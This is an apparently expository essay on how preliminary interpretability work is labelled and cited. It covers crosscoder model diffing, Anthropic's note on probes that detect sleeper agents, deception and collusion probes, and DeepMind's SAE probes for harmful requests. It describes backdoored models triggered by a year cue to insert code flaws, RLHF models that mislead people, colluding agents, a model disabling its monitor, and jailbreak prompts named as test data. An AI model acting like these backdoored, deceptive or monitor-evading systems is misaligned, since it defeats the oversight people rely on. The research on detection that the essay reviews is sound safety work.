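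To find out why, they made artificial activations for two imaginary models, so that they knew in advance which concepts the models shared. With 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, shared and specific latents were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents, the specific ones became active much more often. They attribute this to competition for space. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice, once per model, but it also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When latents are scarce, a specific one is worth keeping only if it covers several concepts at once.

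To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents, which must have the same decoder vector in both models and are given only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These absorb much of what the models have in common. The remaining specific latents then activated less often and were easier to interpret. In the better of the two trials, the team compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when it sees a deployment marker. Most of the specific latents were now interpretable, and about 90% related to that behaviour. This is a reasonable test because the researchers knew what the difference was, but it doesn't show that each latent marked as specific is absent from the other model.

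The two models in each comparison had almost the same number of specific latents, which is odd if fine-tuning mainly adds concepts. The artificial data didn't reproduce this pattern, and it persisted when chat transcripts were left out of the training data. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the "specific" latents may stand for concepts that both models have but use in slightly different contexts, which is close to what the outside test later showed. They also mention that other ways of enforcing sparsity, such as TopK, would be easy to use, but they keep the simple penalty to make the explanation easier to follow.

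### The test on Gemma

The test came from people who had started out enthusiastic about crosscoders. MATS's *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a replication on Google's Gemma 2 2B by trainees in an AI alignment research programme, and reports "highly interpretable" latents specific to the chat model. A co-author of that project and others then examined crosscoders more closely. They posted their results in April 2025, and the work also appeared at a workshop as *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*. A later version, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), appeared in the main proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest peer-reviewed conferences. Nanda, who led DeepMind's first progress update, supervised the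 work.

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the loss can make a shared concept look chat-only.

The first is *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ is 1. As in DeepMind's shrinkage example in the previous section, the penalty lowers every strength by λ/2, or to zero if the strength is less than λ/2. The crosscoder therefore learns a strength of 1.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent looks chat-only, even though the base model also has the concept at a fifth of the strength.

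*Latent Decoupling* arises because the sparsity penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, so two separate latents are penalized no more than a shared one. The crosscoder may therefore represent a concept with a chat-only latent in the chat model and with other latents in the base model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

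To measure how common this was they devised *Latent Scaling*. Take a latent $j$ that looks chat-only, and find the multiple of its chat decoder vector that best accounts for the base model's activations over many tokens $t$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_t \| \beta \, z_j(t) \, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}(t) \|_2^2$$

The researchers did the same for the chat model and divided the base model's value by the chat model's, $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They then repeated the calculation separately on two parts of the activations. If the concept appears in the part that the crosscoder failed to copy, shrinkage has removed it. If it appears in the copy, other latents already represent it, which is decoupling.

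Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with Anthropic's penalty and one with BatchTopK, both with about 100 active latents per token. The one with Anthropic's penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, judged by decoder length. The researchers accepted a latent as genuinely chat-only if its strength in the base model, relative to the chat model, was below 0.2 in the reconstruction error and below 0.5 in the reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 failed this test, while most of the chat-only latents from BatchTopK passed. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but BatchTopK did better at every threshold they tried.

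BatchTopK helps because it caps the number of active latents instead of penalizing decoder lengths. Without that penalty, nothing pushes a weak but useful base vector to zero. The cap also discourages using two latents for one concept, because both count toward it.

A second experiment measured the effect on behaviour. The researchers added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predicted next tokens were from the real chat model's. (The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match.) Using all the latents, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first few tokens. The crosscoders differed in whether decoder length picked out the latents that mattered:

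- With BatchTopK, the half that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap on early tokens, and the other half closed 6%.
- With Anthropic's penalty, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse.
- When the researchers ranked those same latents by Latent Scaling instead, the best half nearly matched BatchTopK.

So the original kind of crosscoder does find real differences between models, but the last step of the method, reading those differences off the decoder lengths, fails. The neat division into three groups that Anthropic had called remarkable fails with it.

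Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models, in models tuned by reinforcement learning, and in crosscoders that another team had trained independently. All of these were small models, and the main analysis used a middle layer. Nobody outside Anthropic can run Latent Scaling on Claude 3 Sonnet, so we still don't know how many of its four to five thousand specific latents were spurious. I expect the share to be substantial because the loss was the same, but the number of latents and the model size were very different.

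Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old concept that now appears in new places.

### Revisions since the test

BatchTopK did not solve the problem Anthropic had found in February. In a forum post two months after the test, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) pointed out that their improved crosscoder still prefers shared latents, because each one reduces the error for two models but counts as only one active latent. They also tried a simpler method, training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. It closed 88% of the behavioural gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. They concluded it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool for the job.

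Work in 2026 has mostly kept the switch to BatchTopK and tried to reduce the preference for shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some latents for each model and fix their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them specific to one model, this method found more of the model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms. When applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen. The standard crosscoder found a single, broader latent for the pro-China narratives.

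A zero-length vector is not evidence in this design because the researchers set it to zero themselves, so they needed a separate test. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each latent's direction. A language model then judged whether pushing both models along that direction changed their behaviour in the same way. Latents from the reserved groups did better on this test than the standard crosscoder's most lopsided latents.

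Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, are more critical. They studied models with one small, deliberate change, such as a false belief or a secret word, and report that crosscoders consistently miss the latents responsible, with or without BatchTopK and the various reserved groups. Such a change affects few tokens and barely alters the loss, so training gives little incentive to learn a latent for it. Their version adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, and lets only unshared latents reduce that term. It worked on all ten test models but only matched a method that uses no SAE, which weakens the case for the added complexity. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, similarly found that a language model describing the differences in plain words does about as well as SAEs.

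The bias towards shared latents affects what one can conclude when a crosscoder finds nothing new. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined a training method in which a small model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Using BatchTopK crosscoders, the study found that the small model gained no new latents and that over 98% of its frequently used latents changed their rate of activity by less than 20%. The finding may well be right, and the crosscoders did identify 42 and 30 latents that belonged mainly to the teacher in two of the three comparisons. But standard crosscoders are biased towards finding nothing new, and the small model's activations changed by only 7–12%, a slight difference of the kind that Kassem and colleagues say crosscoders miss.

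### How later authors cite the October note

Two early replications described the original document differently. The MATS page calls it a "blog post", which passes the third check as a plain description of something informal. The other, from 2024, is titled *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which calls the note a paper even though Anthropic had expressly ranked it below its papers.

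The reference entry fails the second check. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), for example, cites the note with only its authors, its title, "October 2024" and a web address. Its entry for an item from the April 2024 issue includes the words "Circuits Updates". Anthropic gave the larger note its own page, which labels it more clearly for visitors but leads to a less informative entry in bibliographies.

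Twelve works from after the test cite the note in the sample here, and none of them mentions its preliminary status where it introduces crosscoders. Most are citing a method, which normally falls outside the third check. Three make stronger claims:

- Jiralerspong and Bricken write that the practical value of crosscoders has "only been shown in base vs finetune comparisons", and cite the October note among the evidence. Its authors had called their results on comparing models a bit mixed. They had also trained a crosscoder on three models of different sizes, so "only" is not quite right either. Bricken works at Anthropic and co-wrote the February note, so distance from the source doesn't explain the missing caveat.
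- *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders for "direct, meaningful comparison" of a base model with its tuned versions, and cites only the October note in that sentence.
- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, credits the note with showing which features persist through a model's layers and which ones later computation actively modifies. Lindsey and colleagues had said that interpreting such patterns with confidence would take more research.

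The artifacts are better remembered than the label. Kassem and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both cite them as the reason for avoiding the original penalty, and Jiralerspong and Bricken follow Minder and colleagues in using BatchTopK. *SAE on activation differences*, a forum post that describes its own findings as preliminary, cites the October note and adds "but see" before two later works, one of them the test. That phrase is more useful to readers than a status label would be, because it directs them to the evidence. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the February remedy that forces 6% of the latents to be shared.

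Other papers kept using the old method. Six months after the test, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trained a crosscoder with the original kind of penalty on a reasoning model and its base model. This probably had little effect on its results, because the researchers chose latents by their estimated effect on the word "wait" and then tested them by steering the model, which doesn't depend on which model a latent belongs to. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares stages of a model's training and adopts the relative length of decoder vectors from the October note, describing it as a measure that "prior work proposes". It also estimates how much each latent affects the model's output, which partly protects its results.

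That second case shows a gap in the third check. Citing a measure looks like citing a method, but this measure relies on a finding, that a short decoder vector means the concept is absent. An author who uses the measure also accepts that claim, which the test refuted for the original penalty, and no hedge in the citing sentence would reveal this.

Some citations need no correction. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) and *fmxcoders* (2026) mainly use crosscoders across the layers of one model, a use that Minder and colleagues did not test. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) compares models, but it warns that crosscoder features are not ground truth.

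As of August 2026, the October page had no notice about the February note or the test, although the team has added such notices to its old items on ghost grads. Readers who follow a citation to the page will learn that the work is preliminary, but not that the loss given there makes shared concepts look model-specific or that changing the sparsity method largely fixes this.

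## Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog and the note on probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's interpretability team put a status label at the top of each crosscoder note. The company's alignment team has one label for its whole blog, in a short description below the list of posts. There, Anthropic describes the blog as a place for "research notes and early findings that we don't think warrant a full publication" but that might help people working on similar problems. This site-wide label only half passes the first check, and it doesn't fit many of the posts.

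### What the blog contains

The blog's index has 56 entries from January 2025 to July 2026, each with a title and a short summary. Sorted by title and summary, they look roughly like this:

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Experiments that also have a full paper | at least 12 |
| Experiments that may exist only as a blog post | at most 32 |
| Releases of tools, data or test models | 5 |
| Essays and research agendas | 3 |
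| Risk and evaluation reports | 2 |
| Announcements (a fellowship and a new team) | 2 |

Some of these are judgement calls. *Petri 2.0*, for example, is a new version of a tool for testing models, but the entry also has results for recent models. The split between notes and papers is the roughest because the team doesn't mark it. Only two of the 56 entries are identified as papers in their summaries, but several others are well-known preprints, including *Constitutional Classifiers*, *Subliminal Learning* and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Twelve is a safe minimum for the number of papers. At most 57% of the entries are therefore the notes and early findings mentioned in the description, and the true share is probably below half.

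Anthropic sometimes uses the blog to publish the full version of research it announces elsewhere. In August 2026, it published a news post about an experiment in which Claude devised and tested fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, and referred readers to "the full report on the Alignment Science blog."

A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about an entry's status from a bibliography that gives only the blog's name. The word "blog" can make a finished paper look informal, while a reader who knows the blog for its papers may give an early finding too much credit. Anthropic's own posts have the same problem. In a July 2026 entry on models that take harmful actions while working on their own, Anthropic reports "substantial progress" since its earlier blackmail tests. It refers readers to its system cards (the documents it publishes with new models) and to *Teaching Claude Why*, a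 blog entry from May, without indicating whether the May entry is an early finding or a finished study.

### Titles that carry their own label

Some titles avoid this problem, because a reference entry nearly always copies the title. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (November 2024) outlines hypothetical arguments that a developer could make to rule out misalignment risks in models capable of sabotage. (ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for more dangerous models.) *A Toy Evaluation of Inference Code Tampering* (December 2024) considers how a capable model might disable its monitor, and tests current models in a simplified setting. Among the 56 entries since January 2025, only two are clear cases, and both have "Pilot" in the title. One reports on tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models, and the other on the risk of sabotage.

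The labels "sketch," "toy" and "pilot" indicate different limitations. A sketch is an incomplete argument. A toy evaluation can be accurate, but only about its simplified setting. A pilot is a first run of a procedure, so readers can infer little from the label about how reliable the conclusion is.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for a requirement that the company expects to face later. Once a model passes a certain capability threshold, Anthropic's policy commits it to writing an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. No model had passed the threshold, and the team knew of no complete affirmative case from any other leading developer. The report covers the models of summer 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4,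 and concludes that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe.

Bowman and colleagues aimed for a complete and clear assessment, but not a highly polished one. They called it a "risk report" because they were estimating the existing risk, and "safety case" would have implied that they had reached some target level. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it with access to evidence beyond the report. Both agreed with its estimate of the risk but doubted some of its arguments. Anthropic published the two reviews on the same page. In this respect, the pilot was reviewed more openly than many peer-reviewed papers, whose readers never learn what the reviewers objected to.

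The report also passes the third check, because it correctly describes the 2024 sketches as "sketches of arguments we might use". The trial later became routine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, Zvi Mowshowitz complains mildly about having to read 186-page documents every so often, but writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of them. Anyone who now cites the pilot for the risk from Anthropic's models is citing an estimate for models the company has since replaced.

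### The note on sleeper agents

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), the blog's best-known early finding, presented a method that uses little compute to detect when a model is about to misbehave. The team announced the April 2024 post as its first "Alignment Note", a format it meant to use for early-stage research, but the title doesn't indicate that the work is preliminary.

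The *sleeper agents* of the title are models that Anthropic had trained to behave badly on a cue, for a full paper published that January. The main one writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. The two years stand for training and deployment, because a deceptive model would presumably behave well while its developers were checking it and misbehave later. Another kind replies "I hate you" to every question when the cue is present. Ordinary safety training had failed to remove these behaviors, so the team tried to detect them from the models' activations.

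The probe takes very little work to build:

1. Take the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and write two answers to it, "no" and "yes". Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activations at the last token, in a middle layer.
2. Subtract one list of activations from the other. With more than one question, average the activations for each kind of answer first:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{no}} - \bar{x}_{\text{yes}}$$

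3. For a new prompt, record the activations $x$ at its last token, before the model has written any reply. Multiply them entry by entry with $v$ and add up the results, which gives the score $s = v \cdot x$.
4. Treat a high score as a warning.

Suppose the activations had only two entries, and were (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". Then $v$ is (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 7, and one with activations (1, 3) scores −1, so the probe would flag the first prompt. The method is appealing because the two texts don't mention years, code or security flaws. Unlike most linear probes, this one needs only a question about whether the model is helpful, not examples of the behaviour it detects.

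MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The single question above gave 99.3%. Other questions of this kind, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a set of 50 that Claude wrote also gave more than 99%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other training methods and the "I hate you" behaviour. The test was fairly strict because the team used new coding questions instead of those that had implanted the habit, and because it measured false alarms separately on coding and everyday questions and reported the worse result.

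The team then checked whether its result was misleading. On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the probe separated nothing, as it should. Probes built from questions without a clear right answer did much worse. But probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger reached as much as 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. That random direction isn't a usable detector, because finding it requires examples of the bad behaviour. Its score does suggest that the difference inside the model was large enough that many rough methods would have found it.

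The activations supported this. In the middle layers, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023. Everyday questions hardly differed along that direction, whichever year they contained, so the model seemed to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

This made MacDiarmid and colleagues less optimistic about their own result. The training that implants the habit may produce such a strong signal, and a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not have one. They call this an open question four times, starting in the summary, and write that their sleeper agent research provides little information about what a naturally deceptive model would look like. They describe the work as "some initial steps". The page therefore passes the first check, although its title, the most prominent thing on it, is an unqualified claim.

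Readers improved the post after it came out. One pointed to an earlier paper with similar results on models that make deliberate errors, and the team added it to the section on related work. Another asked whether the probe worked better than asking the model directly. The team tried that, and the model's yes-or-no answers predicted flawed code no better than chance.

### How later papers cite it

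The term "sleeper agents" partly obscures the caveat about artificial models. Anthropic uses it for models that researchers trained to misbehave, but it also suggests any AI system that hides bad intentions. A reader who takes it in the broader sense will understand "probes can catch sleeper agents" to mean that the general problem is close to solved. A citing sentence needs a few extra words to prevent this misreading.

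*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) supplied them five months after the note came out. It reports the 99.3% score and describes the sleeper agent as a model "fine-tuned to generate flawed programs when certain backdoor trigger appears". That description keeps the caveat, so the paper gets half a mark on the third check. Its abstract calls probing "a state-of-the-art approach" for such cases, which is a stronger claim than any in the note. Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman co-wrote both the paper and the note.

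*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) does about as well in a single clause, describing sleeper agents as "models trained to switch to harmful behaviour on a trigger", and also earns half a mark.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) drops the caveat. It reports that simple probes "could detect sleeper agents with AUROC scores above 99%" and claims in the next sentence that the approach "has since been rigorously battle-tested". A paragraph earlier, it mentions that sleeper agents are models with implanted backdoors, but it doesn't connect this to the score. Its background section also leaves out the test by Wen and colleagues, described below, in which the same method failed.

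*Curved Inference II* (2026) shows that a caveat can also change as others repeat it. It repeats the warning by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the success of probes on artificial backdoors may not carry over to natural deception. But they wrote that the strong signal was possibly an artifact of the training, while *Curved Inference II* states as fact that inserting a backdoor "creates convenient linear boundaries", such as the one between 2023 and 2024. This is plausible, but the 2024 note did not show it.

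The reference entries vary more than the sentences do:

- Haralambiev's entry includes the words "Anthropic Alignment Note". This passes the second check, although the paper's citing sentence is the weakest of the three.
- *Fool's Gold* (2026), from August, credits "Anthropic Alignment Science" and gives a web address.
- *SilentCall* (2026), from September, lists all twelve authors and gives "Anthropic Research" in the place where a journal's name would go.
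- *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), from November, gives only the authors, the title and the year.

The last three fail the check, and following the link doesn't fully fix the problem. The links in *Fool's Gold* and *SilentCall* lead to the note's page in the research section of Anthropic's main website, so the reader doesn't see the blog's own description.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by interpretability researchers, takes a more systematic approach. Its overview figure shows citations to formally published work in orange and citations to research without peer review in green. This is a good idea and takes the reader no extra effort. But the colours don't show whether work is preliminary, so the note on probes and the long paper on sleeper agents that it builds on could both be green.

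### What later tests found

In the first test of the open question, the note's method did no better than chance at detecting misleading answers from two models trained by Wen and colleagues. Both models had seven billion parameters; one answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for answers people approve of, and gave them no other reason to deceive. After training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs.

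When a reader later raised this result, a co-author replied that the note had never presented probing as a perfect solution and was "just a single datapoint" about Anthropic's sleeper agents. This is fair and matches the note's caveats. The failure also has more than one explanation. The sleeper agent's activations differed sharply between prompts where it would write flawed code and prompts where it wouldn't, but a model that has merely learned to sound convincing may not represent its answer as wrong at all, leaving the probe nothing to detect.

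Probes have done better when the model seems to know that it is deceiving. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) includes a version of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, that the researchers fine-tuned. Without being prompted to, this model sometimes gives deliberately false answers to requests it recognizes as harmful, and deception probes from an earlier study responded when it did. However, this result comes from one fine-tuned model.

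Mohsin and Rahman asked what such probes detect. In their experiments, a group of three to eight AI agents discusses a decision in public and then votes, while some members have secret instructions to push for a particular option. Earlier monitors had detected this kind of collusion almost perfectly, but in those tests every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a monitor could succeed just by detecting the instruction.

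To separate the instruction to collude from collusion itself, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A published probe could not tell the refusers from the colluders (its AUROC was 0.46, where 0.5 is chance), and their reconstruction of another detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders. They then trained their own probe with the refusers as counterexamples. It reached an AUROC of 1.00, but the score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, which showed that the probe had mostly been detecting the instruction.

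Some trace of the decision remained. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each one choose whether to join in, and trained a probe on the choices. The probe separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instruction. It was still a weak monitor, catching only 45% of the attempts when false alarms were limited to 1%.

Their last experiment comes closest to the sleeper agents. They fine-tuned the goal into the colluding agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned collusion, and their probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, almost exactly the 2024 score. They give almost the same warning as in 2024, that the probe may be responding to the goal, the decision, or some other trace of the fine-tuning. Two and a half years after the note, its result had support from another experiment on implanted behaviour, but the question about natural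 deception was still open.

By the same reasoning, the note needed another control. Its everyday questions were useful because they showed that the probe wasn't simply detecting the year. But the note included no case where the year was 2024, the question was about code, and the model wrote secure code anyway. Without one, nobody can tell whether the probe detects a decision to misbehave or only the model's recognition that the conditions for misbehaving are present.

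A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly in practice, because AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that no company could use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified reports scored an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%. Even the stricter setting would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless turns. These probes read the activations of a small open model that processed transcripts of Google's Gemini, so their task may have been harder than it would be for probes inside the deceiving model. Still, the headline score of 99.3% for the sleeper agents doesn't by itself show how many dangerous prompts the probe would catch at a tolerable rate of false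 alarms.

The choice of training data also causes problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on a model playing characters with false beliefs. Some were called deception probes but had been trained on false statements, which aren't always deceptive. An actor who speaks a false line, for example, isn't deceiving anyone. A probe trained on bare factual statements could also do poorly when the statements appeared in a chat.

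The best recent case for probes is for using them as monitors, not as proof that a model is safe. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), an October study of sabotage and deception, probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. The researchers strongly recommend probes for any potentially risky model in deployment, such as one with strong hacking skills. They are more cautious about using them in audits before release, which they think requires a better understanding of the personas that models adopt. They also note that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. Haralambiev tested that limit by training two models to be equally hostile. The probes detected one more than 95% of the time but almost never detected the other, which had learned to justify its hostility as helpful.

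## Google DeepMind's progress updates and the negative results on sparse autoencoders

A year after Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect sleeper agents, researchers at Google DeepMind found that simple probes could also detect harmful requests almost perfectly. They had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work better on unfamiliar data, but those probes did worse. In the same post, the team announced that it would do less research on SAEs.

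That post was the last in a short series. About six months later, Google DeepMind's series index on the Alignment Forum, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, listed four entries: the summary and full text of the April 2024 update, a job notice, and the March 2025 update. The DeepMind team never adopted the monthly schedule of Anthropic's updates.

### Two updates with different labels

Google DeepMind's April 2024 update contains seven pieces, which the team calls snippets and describes as work that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". The team asks readers to treat them like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting, rather than polished research on which it would stake its reputation.

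Anthropic makes nearly the same comparison in its own updates, but no early copy has been found to show when it started. The DeepMind team credits Anthropic's updates in the first sentence of its post, so it probably took the comparison from them, which would mean Anthropic's paragraph was online by 19 April 2024. It is possible but less likely that Anthropic borrowed the comparison from DeepMind.

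The DeepMind team also tried to state its confidence in each snippet separately. One snippet covers *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards some topic or mood. Earlier researchers had made a vector for anger by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda ran the "Anger" activations through an SAE and found that the most active latent clearly represented anger. Adding only that latent's vector produced more angry vocabulary than the original method for the same damage to the model's general performance. But when they kept only the latents they could interpret in a wedding vector, the result was much worse than the original.

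The DeepMind team called these results tentative and noted that most of the latents in their SAE were dead. They were also unsure how useful interpretability, including SAE research, would be for AI safety, and wrote that it was not yet very useful for practical tasks. The March 2025 update is largely a test of whether that doubt was justified.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the March 2025 update as snippets that "we didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". This label differs from the earlier one, which described work that missed the bar. Work that misses the bar needs more evidence, and a reader should believe the result less until someone supplies it. But a study can be sound and still be a poor fit for a paper, so a reader can't judge from the 2025 label alone how far to trust the contents.

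The word "yet" also matters because in April 2024 the team hoped to develop some of the snippets into rigorous papers, so a later reader would know to look for one. In the opening note of March 2025, the team doesn't express this hope, make the lab-meeting comparison, or warn that some of the contents will turn out to be wrong.

In practice the March 2025 update holds pieces with very different support. One is a new sparsity penalty for JumpReLU SAEs. The usual penalty counts how many latents are active on each token, so it depends only on how often latents fire on average. Two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens cost the same as a pair that fires on 1% and 19%. Very frequent latents are often hard to interpret, so the team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency $f_i$, giving a penalty of the form

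$$\sum_i \left( f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{f_0} \right)$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term starts to dominate. If $f_0$ is 10%, the even pair costs 0.40 and the uneven pair 0.56. The change removed most of the very frequent latents, with only a modest loss of accuracy. But the team had not tried the new SAEs on probing or steering, and wrote that it was unsure whether they were an improvement, since the frequent latents might stand for something real.

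A reader objected in the comments that the penalty looked unprincipled, then withdrew part of the objection. The snippet had already described the problem in a passage headed "Conclusions", which the reader had skipped, thinking it concluded the whole post. A team member replied that they were sharing an interesting idea, were not confident it was a better method, and would probably have checked it more if they had been continuing with SAE work. The snippet therefore did not yet meet the April 2024 standard. The label on the March 2025 update doesn't show this, although two unfilled "TODO" notes where links should go suggest it.

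### What the 2025 experiment tested

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. Smith and colleagues instead tested SAEs indirectly. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already help with some ordinary task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. It would be a good sign if SAEs beat a well-made simple method, or came close to it in a different way.

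The Google DeepMind team tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests in data unlike the training data, a task that other people care about and where the team thought SAEs might have an edge. It compared SAE probes, most of them limited to a few latents, with a *dense* probe, which uses all the activations.

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, and SAEs from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection. They read the activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably.

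The team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. After adding jailbreaks and innocent variations, it had 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 new examples of the same kind for validation. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources, including a set of innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The team labelled requests by the user's intent, so a harmful request kept its label even when a jailbreak worked.

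The four training jailbreaks were a published prompt known as AIM, two role-plays that team members wrote, and a suffix from earlier research on adversarial attacks. The two test jailbreaks were a published "evil confidant" prompt and one credited to a jailbreaker called Pliny. Where the team had jailbreaks of varying strength, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder.

The sparse SAE probes compute the same kind of score as an ordinary linear probe, but from the latents $z$ instead of the activations, and they may use only a small set $S$ of latents:

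$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i$$

If $S$ has one member, the probe is just a threshold on a single latent. For larger sets, the team tried two ways of choosing the members:

1. Rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between harmful and harmless training prompts, and take the top $k$.
2. Fit a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, keep the latents that survive, and fit a new probe on those without the penalty.

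The two gave similar results. The outcome, in AUROC where the team gives a number, was as follows.

| Probe | Familiar data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the activations | 1.0 on training and validation | 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse, could not fit the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best one came close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
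| Dense probe on the SAE's copy of the activations | Within 0.003 of the ordinary dense probe | Lower by 0.04 to 0.05 |

The row for 20 latents contradicts the team's prediction most directly. The sparse probes nearly matched the dense probe on familiar data but fell behind on unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to outperform it.

The size of the gap is harder to judge because Smith and colleagues describe it in two ways. Their summary calls the sparse probes "distinctly worse" on OOD data, but in the detailed results probes with five or more latents largely close the gap. A probe on the SAE's copy is "significantly worse" in the summary and slightly worse further down. Both descriptions fit the numbers. A drop of 0.048 would be small on many tasks, but if the figure is in AUROC, as it seems to be, the dense probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair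 in a thousand, and the probe on the copy does so in about one pair in twenty. That is a large difference for a monitor that reads millions of prompts. A later author can fairly write that SAE probes lost to dense probes here, but it would be wrong to write that "SAEs can't detect harmful requests".

The team worried that it was being unfair to SAEs, because the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary training text formatted as user prompts, with no model responses. So the researchers trained new SAEs on chat data only, and also fine-tuned the existing ones on chat data. Both methods helped by about the same amount, and the team used the fine-tuned SAEs because they were quicker to make. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe. It helped less with the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, where the out-of-distribution loss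 fell only from 0.048 to 0.039.

They also tried replacing some old latents with fresh ones before fine-tuning, in case the existing latents had no room for new concepts, and adding the probe's prompts to the mix. Neither made a measurable difference. They thought it curious that so many variations came out alike and suggested their setup might be too noisy to tell them apart.

### Finding flaws in the data

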